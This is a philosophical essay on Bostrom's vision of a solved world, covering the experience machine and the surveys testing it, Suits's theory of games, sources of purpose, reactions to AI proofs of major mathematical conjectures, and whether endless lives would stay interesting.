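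Bostrom also warns against confusing futures that make good stories with futures that are good to live in. Readers enjoy danger, conflict and loss that most people would not enjoy living through. Alexander, for example, imagines a utopian who is tired of bliss and spends a century as Napoleon in a simulation. He then notes that the real eighteenth-century France was full of starving peasants, prisoners and smallpox victims. Bostrom's warning partly answers Alexander's complaint that the book contains no fiction set in a deep utopia, since a lovely life can make a dull novel. But Alexander asked for lives that an outsider would recognise as happy and meaningful, and a story could portray such lives without including a war.

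### Something to take pleasure in

Bostrom adds experience texture because many people find pleasure alone insubstantial. He told Greenberg that people could take pleasure in contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness. In some traditional ideas of heaven, for example, the blessed contemplate God and feel love and happiness as a result. Such experiences combine contemplation with an emotional response, and technology could improve people's capacity for both.

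Engineers could, as Alexander puts it, give someone the critical refinement of the literary scholar Harold Bloom and let them read great books for ever. Or they could make people able to appreciate art as far beyond present humans as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. People could also contemplate scientific truths that others had discovered. Alexander notes that plenty of scholars spend their lives appreciating books and nobody calls those lives meaningless. That is true, but scholars also teach, publish and argue with one another, so they do more than appreciate books.

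Unlike bare pleasure, experience texture also raises the question of whether a feeling corresponds to anything real. Engineers could produce a feeling of profound insight without any actual insight, as some drugs already do. A person who values understanding wants to have grasped something true, and the feeling cannot guarantee that.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), the best-known argument against living for pleasure, describes scientists who could stimulate your brain to give you any experience you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside you would not know you were there. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

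Nozick expected his readers to refuse. He concluded that something matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. That would refute philosophical hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. He suggested three reasons for refusing. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans have made.

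Nozick then imagined other machines to supply what the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that you would have produced yourself. He found even these unsatisfying, and said the most disturbing thing about the machines was "their living of our lives for us". Half a century later, Bostrom asks whether people could live well in a plastic utopia, which contains all three machines.

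The objection that such happiness is false has less force against what Bostrom describes than against the tank. A woman who feels bliss at sunrise in a real wood knows where she is, and nobody has deceived her. Alexander also describes the complaint that wireheading feels like cheating, but people who are born cheerful did nothing to earn their happiness, and hardly anyone thinks it is worth less for that.

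Nozick makes a better version of the complaint in his later book *The Examined Life* (1989), where he writes that people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". The joy of a first child's birth would not fit an ordinary walk. A man who felt the same bliss at a friend's funeral as at a wedding would have lost something, even if he never noticed. Experience texture helps here, since delight is a fitting response to a beautiful sunrise, and so do Pearce's gradients, because they keep moods responsive to events. But we can't use either to work out how much delight a sunrise deserves.

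### Surveys of people inside and outside the machine

Nozick guessed what people would choose but did not test his guess. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) gave the original story to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality.

The answers change when people imagine that they are already in the machine. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) asked groups of 24 American undergraduates to imagine that their whole lives so far had been a simulation, and whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of those who were told nothing about their real life chose to leave. The share was only 13% among students told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50% among those told that they were really multimillionaire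 artists in Monaco.

De Brigard blamed status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. They could swap for free, but only about 10% did. If attachment to reality explained why people refuse Nozick's machine, most people should also want to leave it if they were already inside, even for a life they know nothing about, but barely half of De Brigard's students wanted to leave.

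The prison group is weak evidence, because somebody who cares about reality may still care more about staying out of jail. The Monaco group is more interesting, since half of them turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But they would also have been leaving everybody they knew. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested how much this matters. He offered American adults recruited online a permanent place in a machine, and 42% of 140 thought they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of contact whatever they chose. Of these, 68% thought they should accept. Some of what looks like a bias towards the status quo may therefore be attachment to particular people, which is not irrational.

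In his 2014 paper, Weijers tried to write a fairer story. A stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. Of 77 students, 55% said the machine would be better for him. Weijers also tested intermediate versions, and he reported the effect of each change in later slides. Tidying up Nozick's story while still having people choose for themselves raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Having them choose for a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality added another 12. On these figures, the last change, which removes the status quo in the strict sense, accounts for less than a third of the total shift.

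Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris's machine life was also far more pleasant than his real one. People might choose it for him because they value both pleasure and reality but think pleasure counts for more. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, which should leave a strict hedonist indifferent, and 73 of 81 people recruited online chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls it a serious mistake that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism is fair, but he did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

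These surveys can show whether people react as Nozick thought and suggest why. They have seriously weakened his story as a quick refutation of hedonism. They cannot show whether reality is valuable, because most people might value something that isn't valuable, or fail to value something that is. Weijers doubts that hedonism can be defended even if status quo bias explains the refusals. He cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who is happy because he believes his family and colleagues admire him, but they are all deceiving him. Most people think his life is going worse than he supposes, and they can judge this without considering a change to their own lives.

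De Brigard has since gone further, at least in the title of a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*. He also cites virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment, as evidence. But people in Second Life know they are in it and meet other real people there, so it lacks the features of the tank that trouble most readers.

The survey most relevant to Bostrom replaced the experience machine with a pill. Hindriks and Douven found that 29% of participants would accept the machine and 53% would accept the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill changes people's feelings without putting them in a false world, so it tests whether feelings should suit the situation, not whether reality matters. That is a reasonable criticism of the study, but the same feature makes the pill very similar to Bostrom's lasting pleasure, and nearly half the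 participants still turned the pill down.

### Desires made to fit

Bostrom told Greenberg that people who look down on pleasure might easily change their minds if they could sample what would be available at technological maturity. Such a change would be hard to interpret, because engineers who can produce bliss can also make people approve of it. These people might have discovered that they were wrong, or the treatment might have changed what they care about.

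This is a problem for theories that say a life goes well when people get what they want. Such theories usually escape Nozick's argument, because most people want contact with reality and the tank would deny it to them. But if minds can be redesigned, that desire can be edited away. If a prisoner asks for his freedom and the warden has him edited to love his cell instead, all his desires are satisfied, but hardly anyone would say that the warden had granted his request. A hedonist can reply that the prisoner's pleasure is real however it came about, though many people would see that reply as a reason to reject hedonism.

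Nozick argued in 1989 that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. If he is right, people who had the desire edited out would still lose something by being disconnected from reality, and would have no way of noticing. But he supports the claim mainly with cases that most readers find disturbing, such as parents whose apparently loving children secretly detest them, and redesigning minds could change that reaction too. The reviewer at the Bayesian Investor blog thinks the values Bostrom tries to satisfy are mostly adaptations to recent conditions. If so, present desires are not a neutral standard for judging edited ones.

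People already change their own desires, often sensibly. They learn to like olives, and they ask doctors to help them stop wanting cigarettes. It seems to matter whether a change lets someone enjoy a good they were missing, as learning to follow a string quartet does, or only stops them minding something bad, as when a prisoner stops minding his cell. An edit that makes people content without a purpose is much harder to classify, because they are like the prisoner if purpose is a real good, but more like the smoker if it is only a habit left over from harder times.

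### Whether the same person would enjoy it

Nozick allowed his transformation machine only those changes that were "compatible with our staying us", but did not say which changes those were. Two later philosophers, Bramble and Belshaw, raised the same difficulty about the experience machine. Bramble worried that it might replace a person's consciousness with a different one. Belshaw pointed out that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust as a novelist would find this odd, so the machine would have to erase much of what he knew about himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that both are breaking the rules of the thought experiment, because Nozick's story implies that the person survives. That answer may be enough for a thought experiment, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to have her actual brain altered.

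Some improvements to the mind would threaten a person's identity more than others. A person's mood can improve without changing their memories, friendships or opinions, and people who recover from depression often say they feel like themselves again. Appreciating art far beyond human understanding would require much deeper changes. If engineers enlarged a tree frog's brain until it could enjoy *Hamlet*, it is doubtful that the frog would be the one enjoying it. Experience texture seems more respectable than bare pleasure, but its most ambitious forms could threaten a person's identity more.

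Making the changes slowly would help people survive them as themselves. A woman of fifty has almost none of the desires she had at five, yet nobody thinks the child died. Over several centuries, people might survive much larger changes. Still, many small steps, each harmless, could take someone to a condition they would have refused at the start. Bostrom suggested to Greenberg that moving too far from our present situation may also mean "losing ourselves".

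### The heater's refusal

Bostrom's tale of the rich man's space heater is an extreme case, because the heater wanted nothing until the trustees gave it an AI. Arena Magazine recounts that the heater learns to speak and becomes an international celebrity on its way to superintelligence. According to Alexander, a character asks at the end what would have happened if the heater had refused at the beginning. If it had asked the trustees, soon after the first upgrade, to disconnect the AI so that it could go on being a space heater, would it have been right for them to agree?

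The trustees have some reason to agree. They are supposed to act for the heater's sake, and once it can object, it has a view about its own future. But they gave it the mind that is objecting, and a slightly different design might have made it eager to continue. It also understands very little of what it is turning down. And disconnecting the AI would end the only mind the heater has ever had, rather than return it to a contented life, because a heater without a mind has no life to be contented with.

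The trustees cannot justify their actions by the superintelligent heater's later gratitude, because that gratitude would result partly from how they built the heater, just as the edited prisoner's gratitude to the warden results from the editing. The heater's early refusal also depends on the trustees' choices, so neither response can settle what they should have done.

A human who refuses to be improved is in a stronger position, because she had wants, memories and attachments before anyone made her an offer and can judge the offer by standards the engineers did not give her. She may still be wrong about what would be best for her. But competent adults are generally free to refuse medical treatment that would do them good, and it is hard to see why an offer of bliss should be different. Parents do overrule children who refuse to go to school, but they know from experience the kind of life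 they are preparing the child for, and nobody offering superhuman experience today has that knowledge.

A compromise that let her refuse but kept the offer open would still favor acceptance over time. People who refused could reconsider every year for centuries and would need to say yes only once, because those who accepted and became blissful would hardly ever ask to go back.

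## Activity and purpose when nothing needs doing

Someone who accepted the engineers' offer and felt wonderful every morning would still have to decide how to spend the day. Pleasure and experience texture don't determine how, because a person can have both while lying still. Bostrom's other three rings (autotelic activity, artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement) all concern what people do.

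### Activities with no further aim

Singing in a choir is autotelic for a woman who does it because she loves singing. A machine might sing better and could take her place at the concert, but then she would be sitting in the audience when she wanted to sing. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays a game and ends the day with a Jane Austen novel by the fire. The aristocrat is probably quite happy, and nobody accuses him of wireheading.

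Some people describe their careers this way too. Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* (2026) reports that the mathematician Stefaan Vaes told the Queen of Belgium, when she gave him a prize, that mathematicians choose their profession because they like it. Pierre Deligne, another Belgian mathematician, said he chose the profession when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Both men were also paid, honoured and the first to discover things, so neither had to find out how much he would have enjoyed mathematics without those rewards.

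Plasticity weakens this ring, as it did for the woman who runs to lift her mood. Some people who think they love singing may discover that they wanted the feeling it gives them, which an engineer could produce without the singing. Many absorbing activities also need a goal. A dog walk doesn't, but climbing would make little sense to a climber who didn't care about reaching the top.

### Games and unnecessary obstacles

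Artificial purpose gives people an aim when nothing needs doing. The philosopher Bernard Suits explained how such aims work long before Bostrom wrote about them. In *The Grasshopper*, Suits (1978) turned the idle insect of Aesop's fable into a philosopher who defines what a game is, which Ludwig Wittgenstein had held to be impossible.

Suits's definition of a game has four parts, which golf illustrates. The goal is for a ball to be in a hole, which anyone could describe without mentioning golf. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin for "before the game". The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball. Players must use less efficient means that the rules allow, such as hitting the ball with a club. Finally, they accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible. In Suits's shorter version, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt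 to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Marginalian (2026) quotes a passage adding that outside games, putting needless obstacles in one's own way would be thoroughly irrational.

A robot that dropped a ball into each of eighteen holes would reach the prelusory goal, but its owner would not have played a round of golf. Bostrom used the same example with Greenberg. People in a solved world who want something to do must include limits on the means in the goal itself, so that no technological shortcut counts as success. The runner who could have a faster body by morning can make it her goal to become faster by training. Alexander points out that people already think this way about Everest, where everyone knows that going up by helicopter would be cheating. Bostrom also expects AI to design some challenges that would stretch even enhanced abilities, so players would not need to invent all their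 own.

Suits thought playing games would be the only activity left in utopia. He imagined machines that read people's minds and supply whatever they want, so nobody has to do one thing in order to get another. A man who builds his own house there with a hammer and saw has chosen a slow way of getting a house. He is playing a game, whether or not he thinks of it as one, and so is a scientist who works on a question that computers have already answered. Suits concluded that playing games is central to the ideal of human existence.

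He also saw how it might go wrong. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines utopians who decide that life is not worth living if it is only a game. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the computers' houses and that solved scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they outlaw the computers. Their activities are the same as before, and nothing has made them less enjoyable, but the utopians cannot bear knowing that they are only playing games.

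Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, is readier than Bostrom to recommend such a life. He welcomes the end of paid work but worries that elsewhere in life automation can block human achievement, manipulate people and turn them into "moral patients", who receive well-being but change nothing. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects merging with machines to keep up, because it would make people too dependent on technology and still condemn them to a life of work. He would rather people retreated into virtual worlds to invent and play games, and he writes that the arc of history "bends towards the utopia of games".

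Danaher therefore needs more from games than Bostrom does. Bostrom adds them to a life that already contains great pleasure and beauty, while Danaher wants them to turn passive people back into active ones. To some extent they would. A chess player makes real decisions, blunders and improves, even though the king is only a game piece, and Danaher has a point when he argues that much of what people call virtual is real. But he complained that moral patients change nothing in the world, and a person who wins a game changes little beyond the score and perhaps herself.

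The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that nobody can say what Suits's utopians would play. Suits wanted people to start designing wonderful games at once, but his utopia seems to exclude any game that injures people or requires them to lie. Players with unlimited time would also exhaust games like noughts and crosses, which have a known solution, and Yorke thinks they would exhaust even chess. Danaher finds this too strict. Boxing would do little harm if doctors could repair any injury, and people could switch to a new game when an old one bored them. A game that a machine has solved is spoiled only for players who can understand and remember the solution.

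Arbitrary goals are also easy to abandon. A golfer having a bad day can decide that he doesn't care where the ball goes, and he will be right that nothing depends on it. In a plastic utopia he could have his desire to finish fixed until the eighteenth hole, which would keep him playing without giving him a better reason to play.

### Climbing Everest for someone else

Bostrom accepts that some people will find goals of this kind fake. He told Greenberg that one person could give another a real purpose by coming to want something that only the other could provide. Alexander applies the idea to Everest. Suppose A pledges to be sad unless B climbs the mountain unaided, without a helicopter, robot or rebuilt body. If A can't keep the pledge by willpower, she can have her brain altered so that she does. B cares about A and wants her to be happy, so he now has to climb Everest to achieve something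 he cares about apart from mountaineering. A also has a purpose, because she is helping to give B his.

A need that someone created on purpose is still real. Parents who decide to have a baby create a person who needs feeding every few hours, and even if they wanted somebody to look after, nobody calls the feeding a game. A's unhappiness would likewise feel as bad to her as any other, and B would be callous to ignore it because of how it began.

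But B could also help by asking A to have the change reversed, which in a plastic utopia might take less time than preparing for the climb. If she can reverse it but refuses, she is choosing to stay sad, and B may wonder how far he has to indulge her. If she can't, they have introduced a real danger of misery into a world that had none. They can't remove that danger without spoiling the scheme, because the climb would lose much of its drama if B were certain to reach the summit.

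B's success also adds nothing beyond the climb itself, since A was already happy before the arrangement. B could have had the climb by treating it as a game in the first place. Similarly, if a man set fire to a barn so that his friend in the fire brigade had something to put out, the friend would have an excellent reason to put it out, but he would probably not be proud of his contribution once he learned how the fire had started. The baby is different because the parents want the child and not merely the chores, and the child's life is a new good.

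So B has a genuine reason to climb, but climbing won't satisfy him if he wanted to make the world better off. Alexander calls such solutions a little gimmicky and suggests that competing in something like the World Cup would be a more natural version. This avoids much of the problem because supporters didn't start following football to give the players a purpose, and a winning goal satisfies a hope they would have had anyway.

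### Gifts, promises and rituals

Bostrom's last ring, sociocultural entanglement, covers purposes that arise in this more natural way. Many of them depend on someone wanting something from a particular person. Greenberg suggested the example of a wedding speech. A guest who had an AI write his might deliver a very good speech and still let the couple down, because they wanted to hear what he had to say about them. The same goes for handmade presents. A scarf knitted by someone's grandfather shows how he spent his January, which a better scarf knitted by a machine can't do.

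Traditions can work the same way. Bostrom said in the Greenberg interview that some of them would have ended if people built robots to perform the rituals. Alexander notes that people can't send a robot to church at Easter or have it fast on Yom Kippur in their place. For atheists, he suggests honouring the dead. A hard-working grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, and only they can fulfil that wish.

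A promise to the dead is harder to escape than the Everest arrangement. A can have her wish edited away or tell B to forget it, but a dead grandmother can't release her grandson in either way. It is less clear what he gains by keeping the promise. She will never know, and philosophers disagree about whether anything can be good or bad for someone who has died. If she asked to be remembered, doing so might take only an evening a year, which is little for a man who expects to live for thousands of years. And if she worked hard to give her family an easier life, she may have wanted them to enjoy it.

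All these ties depend on people continuing to care who does a thing. The couple have to care where the speech came from, and the congregation has to want human worshippers. People who could redesign their preferences could let these attitudes lapse. They could also preserve them deliberately to give themselves something to do, but a community that kept up a fast mainly to supply its members with a purpose would be close to A's position, because it would have created a need in order to meet it. The tie is most convincing when people are thinking about the bride, the grandmother or God rather than their own need for purpose.

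Bostrom expects such reasons to fill more of life than they do now. In the interview with Greenberg, he compared what he calls quiet values to stars, which the sun hides during the day. People now have rent to pay and injustices to fight, but if those pressures ended, they might notice reasons that had always been there, such as honouring ancestors or giving a life a beautiful shape. He thinks lives might become more like works of art, whose significance often depends on who made them and how.

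The comparison with stars at sunset describes attention well. Someone nursing a sick child has no time to wonder whether her week has an elegant form, and she might enjoy doing so once the child recovers. Bostrom goes further and says that it would then be right to care about these things more. But stars become easier to see at sunset without getting brighter. Similarly, a consideration that deserved an hour a month in a busy life may deserve more time in an empty one, because nothing competes with it, and still be a slight reason. People who miss being needed may feel that they have lost strong reasons to act, and that more time for slight ones doesn't replace them.

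### Sport without surprises and religion without faith

Alexander is not sure that sport would survive. He thinks weightlifting stays exciting because success depends on biology and training, and nobody fully understands either. In a solved world, a computer could read a lifter's genes, prescribe the perfect training and predict exactly how much he would lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would compete to follow their programmes most strictly, and one would lose because he missed a session to attend his mother's funeral. Team games would be harder to forecast, but a model might still calculate that the Red Sox had a 78.6% chance of winning, with gusts of wind the only remaining uncertainty. If the players had robot bodies, the richest could buy the best one. Officials would need intrusive surveillance to keep contests fair, and would struggle even to define an unfair advantage.

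Some of these difficulties have solutions. Sailors already race in identical boats, and organisers could issue identical bodies. Many marathon runners can predict their finishing time to within a few minutes, know that they will not win, and enter anyway. Winning is a positional good, so it would stay scarce. Speaking of philosophical mysteries, Bostrom suggested to Bi that ignorance might become a scarce commodity in a very long life, something to save like a rare champagne. Athletes and spectators could likewise preserve their ignorance of the result by agreeing not to look at the forecasts.

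These remedies work less well if competitors can redesign their minds. Two lifters with identical bodies might still differ in nerve and patience, but if they could buy those too, the organisers would have to standardise them, and little except luck would be left to decide the result. The hope that some unknown person has a hidden gift would be especially hard to protect, since anyone could destroy it by reading one genome. Sport could continue in a solved world only if people kept large parts of technology out of it and trusted one another to do the same.

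Alexander's first objection to religion as a source of purpose is that minds far beyond ours could find out which religion, if any, is true. If atheism is true, people lose God as a reason for ritual. He thinks proof of one religion would be almost as bad, because believers would know exactly what each act of worship achieved, and going to church would be no more meaningful than doing their taxes. He also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs, or repent of a sinful tendency that neurotechnology could remove.

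Many believers already consider themselves certain, and worship has not become an empty formality for them. People who pray to give thanks or praise are not asking for anything. A man who has his bad temper removed still owes an apology to the people he shouted at. A woman who fasts because her parents and grandparents did could keep fasting even if someone proved that God does not exist.

A finding that there is no God would still damage Bostrom's case. He looks to religion for a purpose that no human made up, and a command from God is the clearest example. Without God, the remaining reasons for ritual come from families and communities, which can change their customs whenever they like.

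### Places where utopia is suspended

The only parts of the book Alexander admires without reservation are a few passing references to zones without utopian technology. A climber who falls into a crevasse there may die, because no tiny robots will carry her back to bed. Alexander asks what should happen if she shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. Climbers might agree on a safe word beforehand, but somebody would have to decide whether zones with no safe word should be legal. He thinks arguing over such rules, and politics generally, could give people a purpose, and that Bostrom barely discusses this.

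He also extends the idea beyond mountains. People who regretted learning the truth about God might go somewhere that erased the knowledge and reduced their intelligence so that they could not rediscover it. Weightlifters could compete in randomly assigned biological bodies, in a place where nobody understood genetics. People tired of bliss might join a farming village like those of the Amish, who avoid much modern technology, and go hungry if the corn failed.

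A zone gives the climber real danger without requiring anyone to arrange to be miserable. Today's mountaineers set a precedent by choosing risks they could avoid by staying at home. But rescuers today try to save a climber even when they may not reach her in time, and they would not leave her to die because she had signed a form. In a zone without a safe word, rescuers could save her easily but would have to refuse, even if she begged. A safe word would make the zone more humane, but also safer than Everest is now, and some visitors would feel that they were playing a game again.

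The same question applies to the farm. If an adult can leave the village for a world of free food, he needs the harvest only because he has chosen to stay, much as a golfer needs clubs only because he has chosen to play golf. The work would be necessary in the old sense only if villagers could not leave. A child born in a closed village would have the purpose that comes from having to work to eat. But her parents would have denied her an easy life to give her that purpose, and it is hard to think of a reason she should accept this.

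### People whom machines have already overtaken

The most encouraging precedent is chess, which has become more popular since Deep Blue's victory. An ordinary phone can now run a program stronger than the world champion. Organisers forbid players to consult one during a game, which is the sort of rule Suits described. Broadcasts often display a computer's evaluation of the position, so spectators know more about it than the players do, and they still watch to see whether the players will find the right move. This counts a little against Alexander's fear that knowledge removes suspense, although the evaluation doesn't predict which player will blunder.

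In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had been among the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was an entity he could not defeat. He had also quarrelled with the Korean association that runs the professional game, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason. Most professionals kept playing, and Lee could have too, since the rules still barred machines from human tournaments. He evidently wanted to be better at Go than machines as well as people.

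Mathematics is a better test of Bostrom's rings, because mathematicians were not playing by rules that excluded an easier method. Until the autumn of 2026, they proved theorems with great effort because there was no other way to get them. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts about three famous open problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI.

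One of October's results proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old son told her that she had been "cooked". Aaronson supposed that she was feeling every emotion at once. He offered as consolation that she had always believed the conjecture when many colleagues doubted it, and that everyone else who cared about solving such problems was now in the same position. Seven weeks later, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved another central conjecture on the same day, Aaronson, who doesn't much like alcohol, wrote a post called *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

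The mathematician Kit Yates describes feeling a stranger kind of loss in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He compares it to waking up to find that a mountain outside the bedroom window has vanished, and fearing that the other landmarks will follow. Suits's remedy is harder to apply here, because mathematicians can ban machines from a competition but can't restore the chance to be the first to solve a problem. Climbers, by contrast, can still climb Everest after somebody has gone up by helicopter, and chess players can start a new game.

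Mathematicians still have proofs to understand. No human has read through the roughly 17 million lines of code in Alpöge's proof, although computer checks confirmed it within a day. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". He also quotes Terence Tao, who thinks something is being lost as the age of lone heroes ends, and who wants mathematicians to care less about being first and more about digesting proofs and finding the right one. Moshkovitz suspects her conjecture has a more natural proof than the "alien" construction the AI used. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer. On that comparison, they might leave finding proofs to AI and still have plenty to study.

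The checks settle that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so De Toffoli and Duede go too far in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* when they argue that AI has not really proved these theorems because a proof must give humans insight. But mathematicians can still want an explanation of a result they don't doubt. *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) prints a letter from a young would-be researcher, published in February, months before these proofs. He feared that AI would make people like him useless, but he expected to keep the pleasure of understanding. He was probably right about the pleasure, because nobody else can understand a theorem for him.

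It is much less certain that anyone will need mathematicians to explain proofs to other people. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and when she asked OpenAI's model Astra for two of the paper's central claims, it assembled them from all over the text. Tao's programme gives mathematicians useful work for as long as machines write proofs better than they explain them. Once machines do both well, a mathematician will work out an explanation because she loves doing it or because a friend wants to hear it from her.

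Most of these reactions are only weeks old, and they come largely from people who chose to publish them. They also mix the loss of jobs with the loss of purpose. De Toffoli and Duede mention the fear that nobody will need human mathematicians, which is partly a fear about jobs. Chess professionals kept an income because audiences pay to watch people play, but hardly anyone would pay to watch someone prove a lemma. A mathematician with a secure income could still try to prove the Riemann hypothesis without looking at Alpöge's code, as students do exercises whose answers are at the back of the book. Suits's scientist would be content with that. Moshkovitz's interest in a more natural proof suggests that some real researchers might be too, though such a proof would still be new.

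## Whether an endless good life would stay interesting

Mathematicians who re-prove old theorems for the love of it might be happy for decades, but in a solved world they could live for thousands of years. Bostrom asks whether such long lives would stay interesting. He distinguishes between feeling bored and having a boring life, which people usually conflate. Engineers who can redesign minds could remove the feeling, but the life could still be boring. Bostrom uses the word "interestingness" for the degree to which a life or experience merits interest. People's feelings don't always match it, since a teenager can be bored by the Grand Canyon and a man on the right drug can be fascinated by a doorknob all afternoon.

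### Peer's table legs

Bostrom uses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), as an example of someone who is never bored but leads a boring life. Peer lives as software in a simulated world and has altered his mind so that he delights in whatever he is doing. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, quotes a passage in which Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because Peer learns nothing new from carving another leg.

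Peer's time in the workshop is more clearly boring than his life as a whole. His passions change at random intervals, and before woodwork he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, contributed new results to higher mathematics and spent 67 years studying the brain. Yudkowsky thought Peer was making table legs because he had used up everything better, but a commenter on the essay thought the table legs had come up at random after some harder subjects. If the commenter is right, Peer is having a dull spell in a fairly interesting life.

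A hedonist would see nothing wrong even if Peer carved table legs for ever. *God Mode is Boring*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, imagines a hundred thousand monks who live permanently in the highest state of meditative bliss, where nothing happens that anyone could tell a story about. Many readers will feel that something is missing, but only an audience needs a story. If the monks' lives are worse for being uninteresting, they must lack something that matters for the monks themselves, such as learning or noticing anything new.

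The reviewer at the Bayesian Investor blog wrote that Bostrom's long discussion of interestingness convinced him he was confused about what kind he valued. His confusion is understandable, because a discovery can be new to the person who makes it or new to the world, and a person may run out of one kind of discovery long before the other.

### How a long life could use up its discoveries

People make their largest personal discoveries early. In her first few years, a child finds out that things still exist when she can't see them, that noises can be words, and that other people have thoughts of their own. Nothing she learns at forty will change her picture of the world as much. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Bostrom's lecturer concedes that his lectures will probably interest his students less than the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. He consoles them by saying that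 they now think at a much higher level, even if they are progressing more slowly in percentage terms. He also suggests that adults who miss childhood may really miss being looked after and having their days free to play.

Over thousands of years, how interesting a life stays depends heavily on whether the rate of progress or the level of understanding matters. If only proportional progress counts, for example, the tenth year of life might be a tenth as interesting as the first, and the hundredth year a hundredth. The total would keep growing, but slowly. A hundred years would contain about 5.2 times as much interest as the first year, a thousand years about 7.5 times, and a million years about 14.4 times. Nearly all of a very long life would then be almost uninteresting. If the level of understanding counts instead, the later years could be the best.

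Bostrom expects diminishing returns to set in quite quickly. He applies the same reasoning to civilisation, which needed to discover evolution only once. He thinks objective interestingness will probably peak around the time people develop superintelligence. It might stay at unprecedented levels for a decade or so. It would then gradually fall far below the level of even fairly stagnant periods of history, because people may already have discovered the most important things. The burst of mathematical results in 2026 fits a climb towards such a peak, but we would also see it if the supply of deep mathematics were endless and machines had started to work through it faster.

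One reason to doubt the forecast is that new ideas combine old ones, so the number of possible ideas grows faster than anybody can explore them. However, this argument considers only how many ideas there are, not how much they matter. Yudkowsky's example of a shallow truth is that 845 times 109 is 92,105. There are infinitely many truths like it, and hardly anyone would want to live another century to learn more of them.

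Other goods, such as fulfilment, may last better than interestingness. Bostrom treats fulfilment separately and suggests that people may be able to have enough of it. A woman who has raised her children and finished the cathedral she designed may be fulfilled, and living quietly for another century needn't make her less fulfilled. But after ten thousand years, her fulfilment would rest on things she could hardly remember.

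A reader's review on Goodreads lists richness as another of the goods that Bostrom considers. In the everyday sense, a life is rich if it contains many kinds of experience. A solved world should provide plenty, since Bostrom expects virtual worlds to seem more real than the physical one. A tourist who visited a new planet every week would have a rich life, but after four hundred planets he might no longer learn anything from them.

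### Elina Makropulos

Half a century before Bostrom's book, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that any human life would become intolerable if it went on long enough. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, has stayed 42 for three hundred years by taking an elixir. She no longer finds joy in anything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

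Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires. Most everyday desires, such as wanting lunch tomorrow, assume that a person will be alive but don't give her a reason to stay alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up, does give her a reason to go on living. Williams thought that if Elina kept the same character, she would eventually run out of such desires, because everything that could happen and mean something to her would already have happened. If her character kept changing, new desires could replace the old ones, but her later life would have so little to do with what she cares about now that she would have no reason to look forward to it as her own.

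Williams also anticipated the idea of removing boredom. He accepted that people are sometimes bored because they haven't noticed or appreciated enough, but pointed out that the same failure can also keep them from being bored. A woman who enjoyed her thousandth year only because of a drug might have stopped paying attention. Bostrom makes a similar point with Peer.

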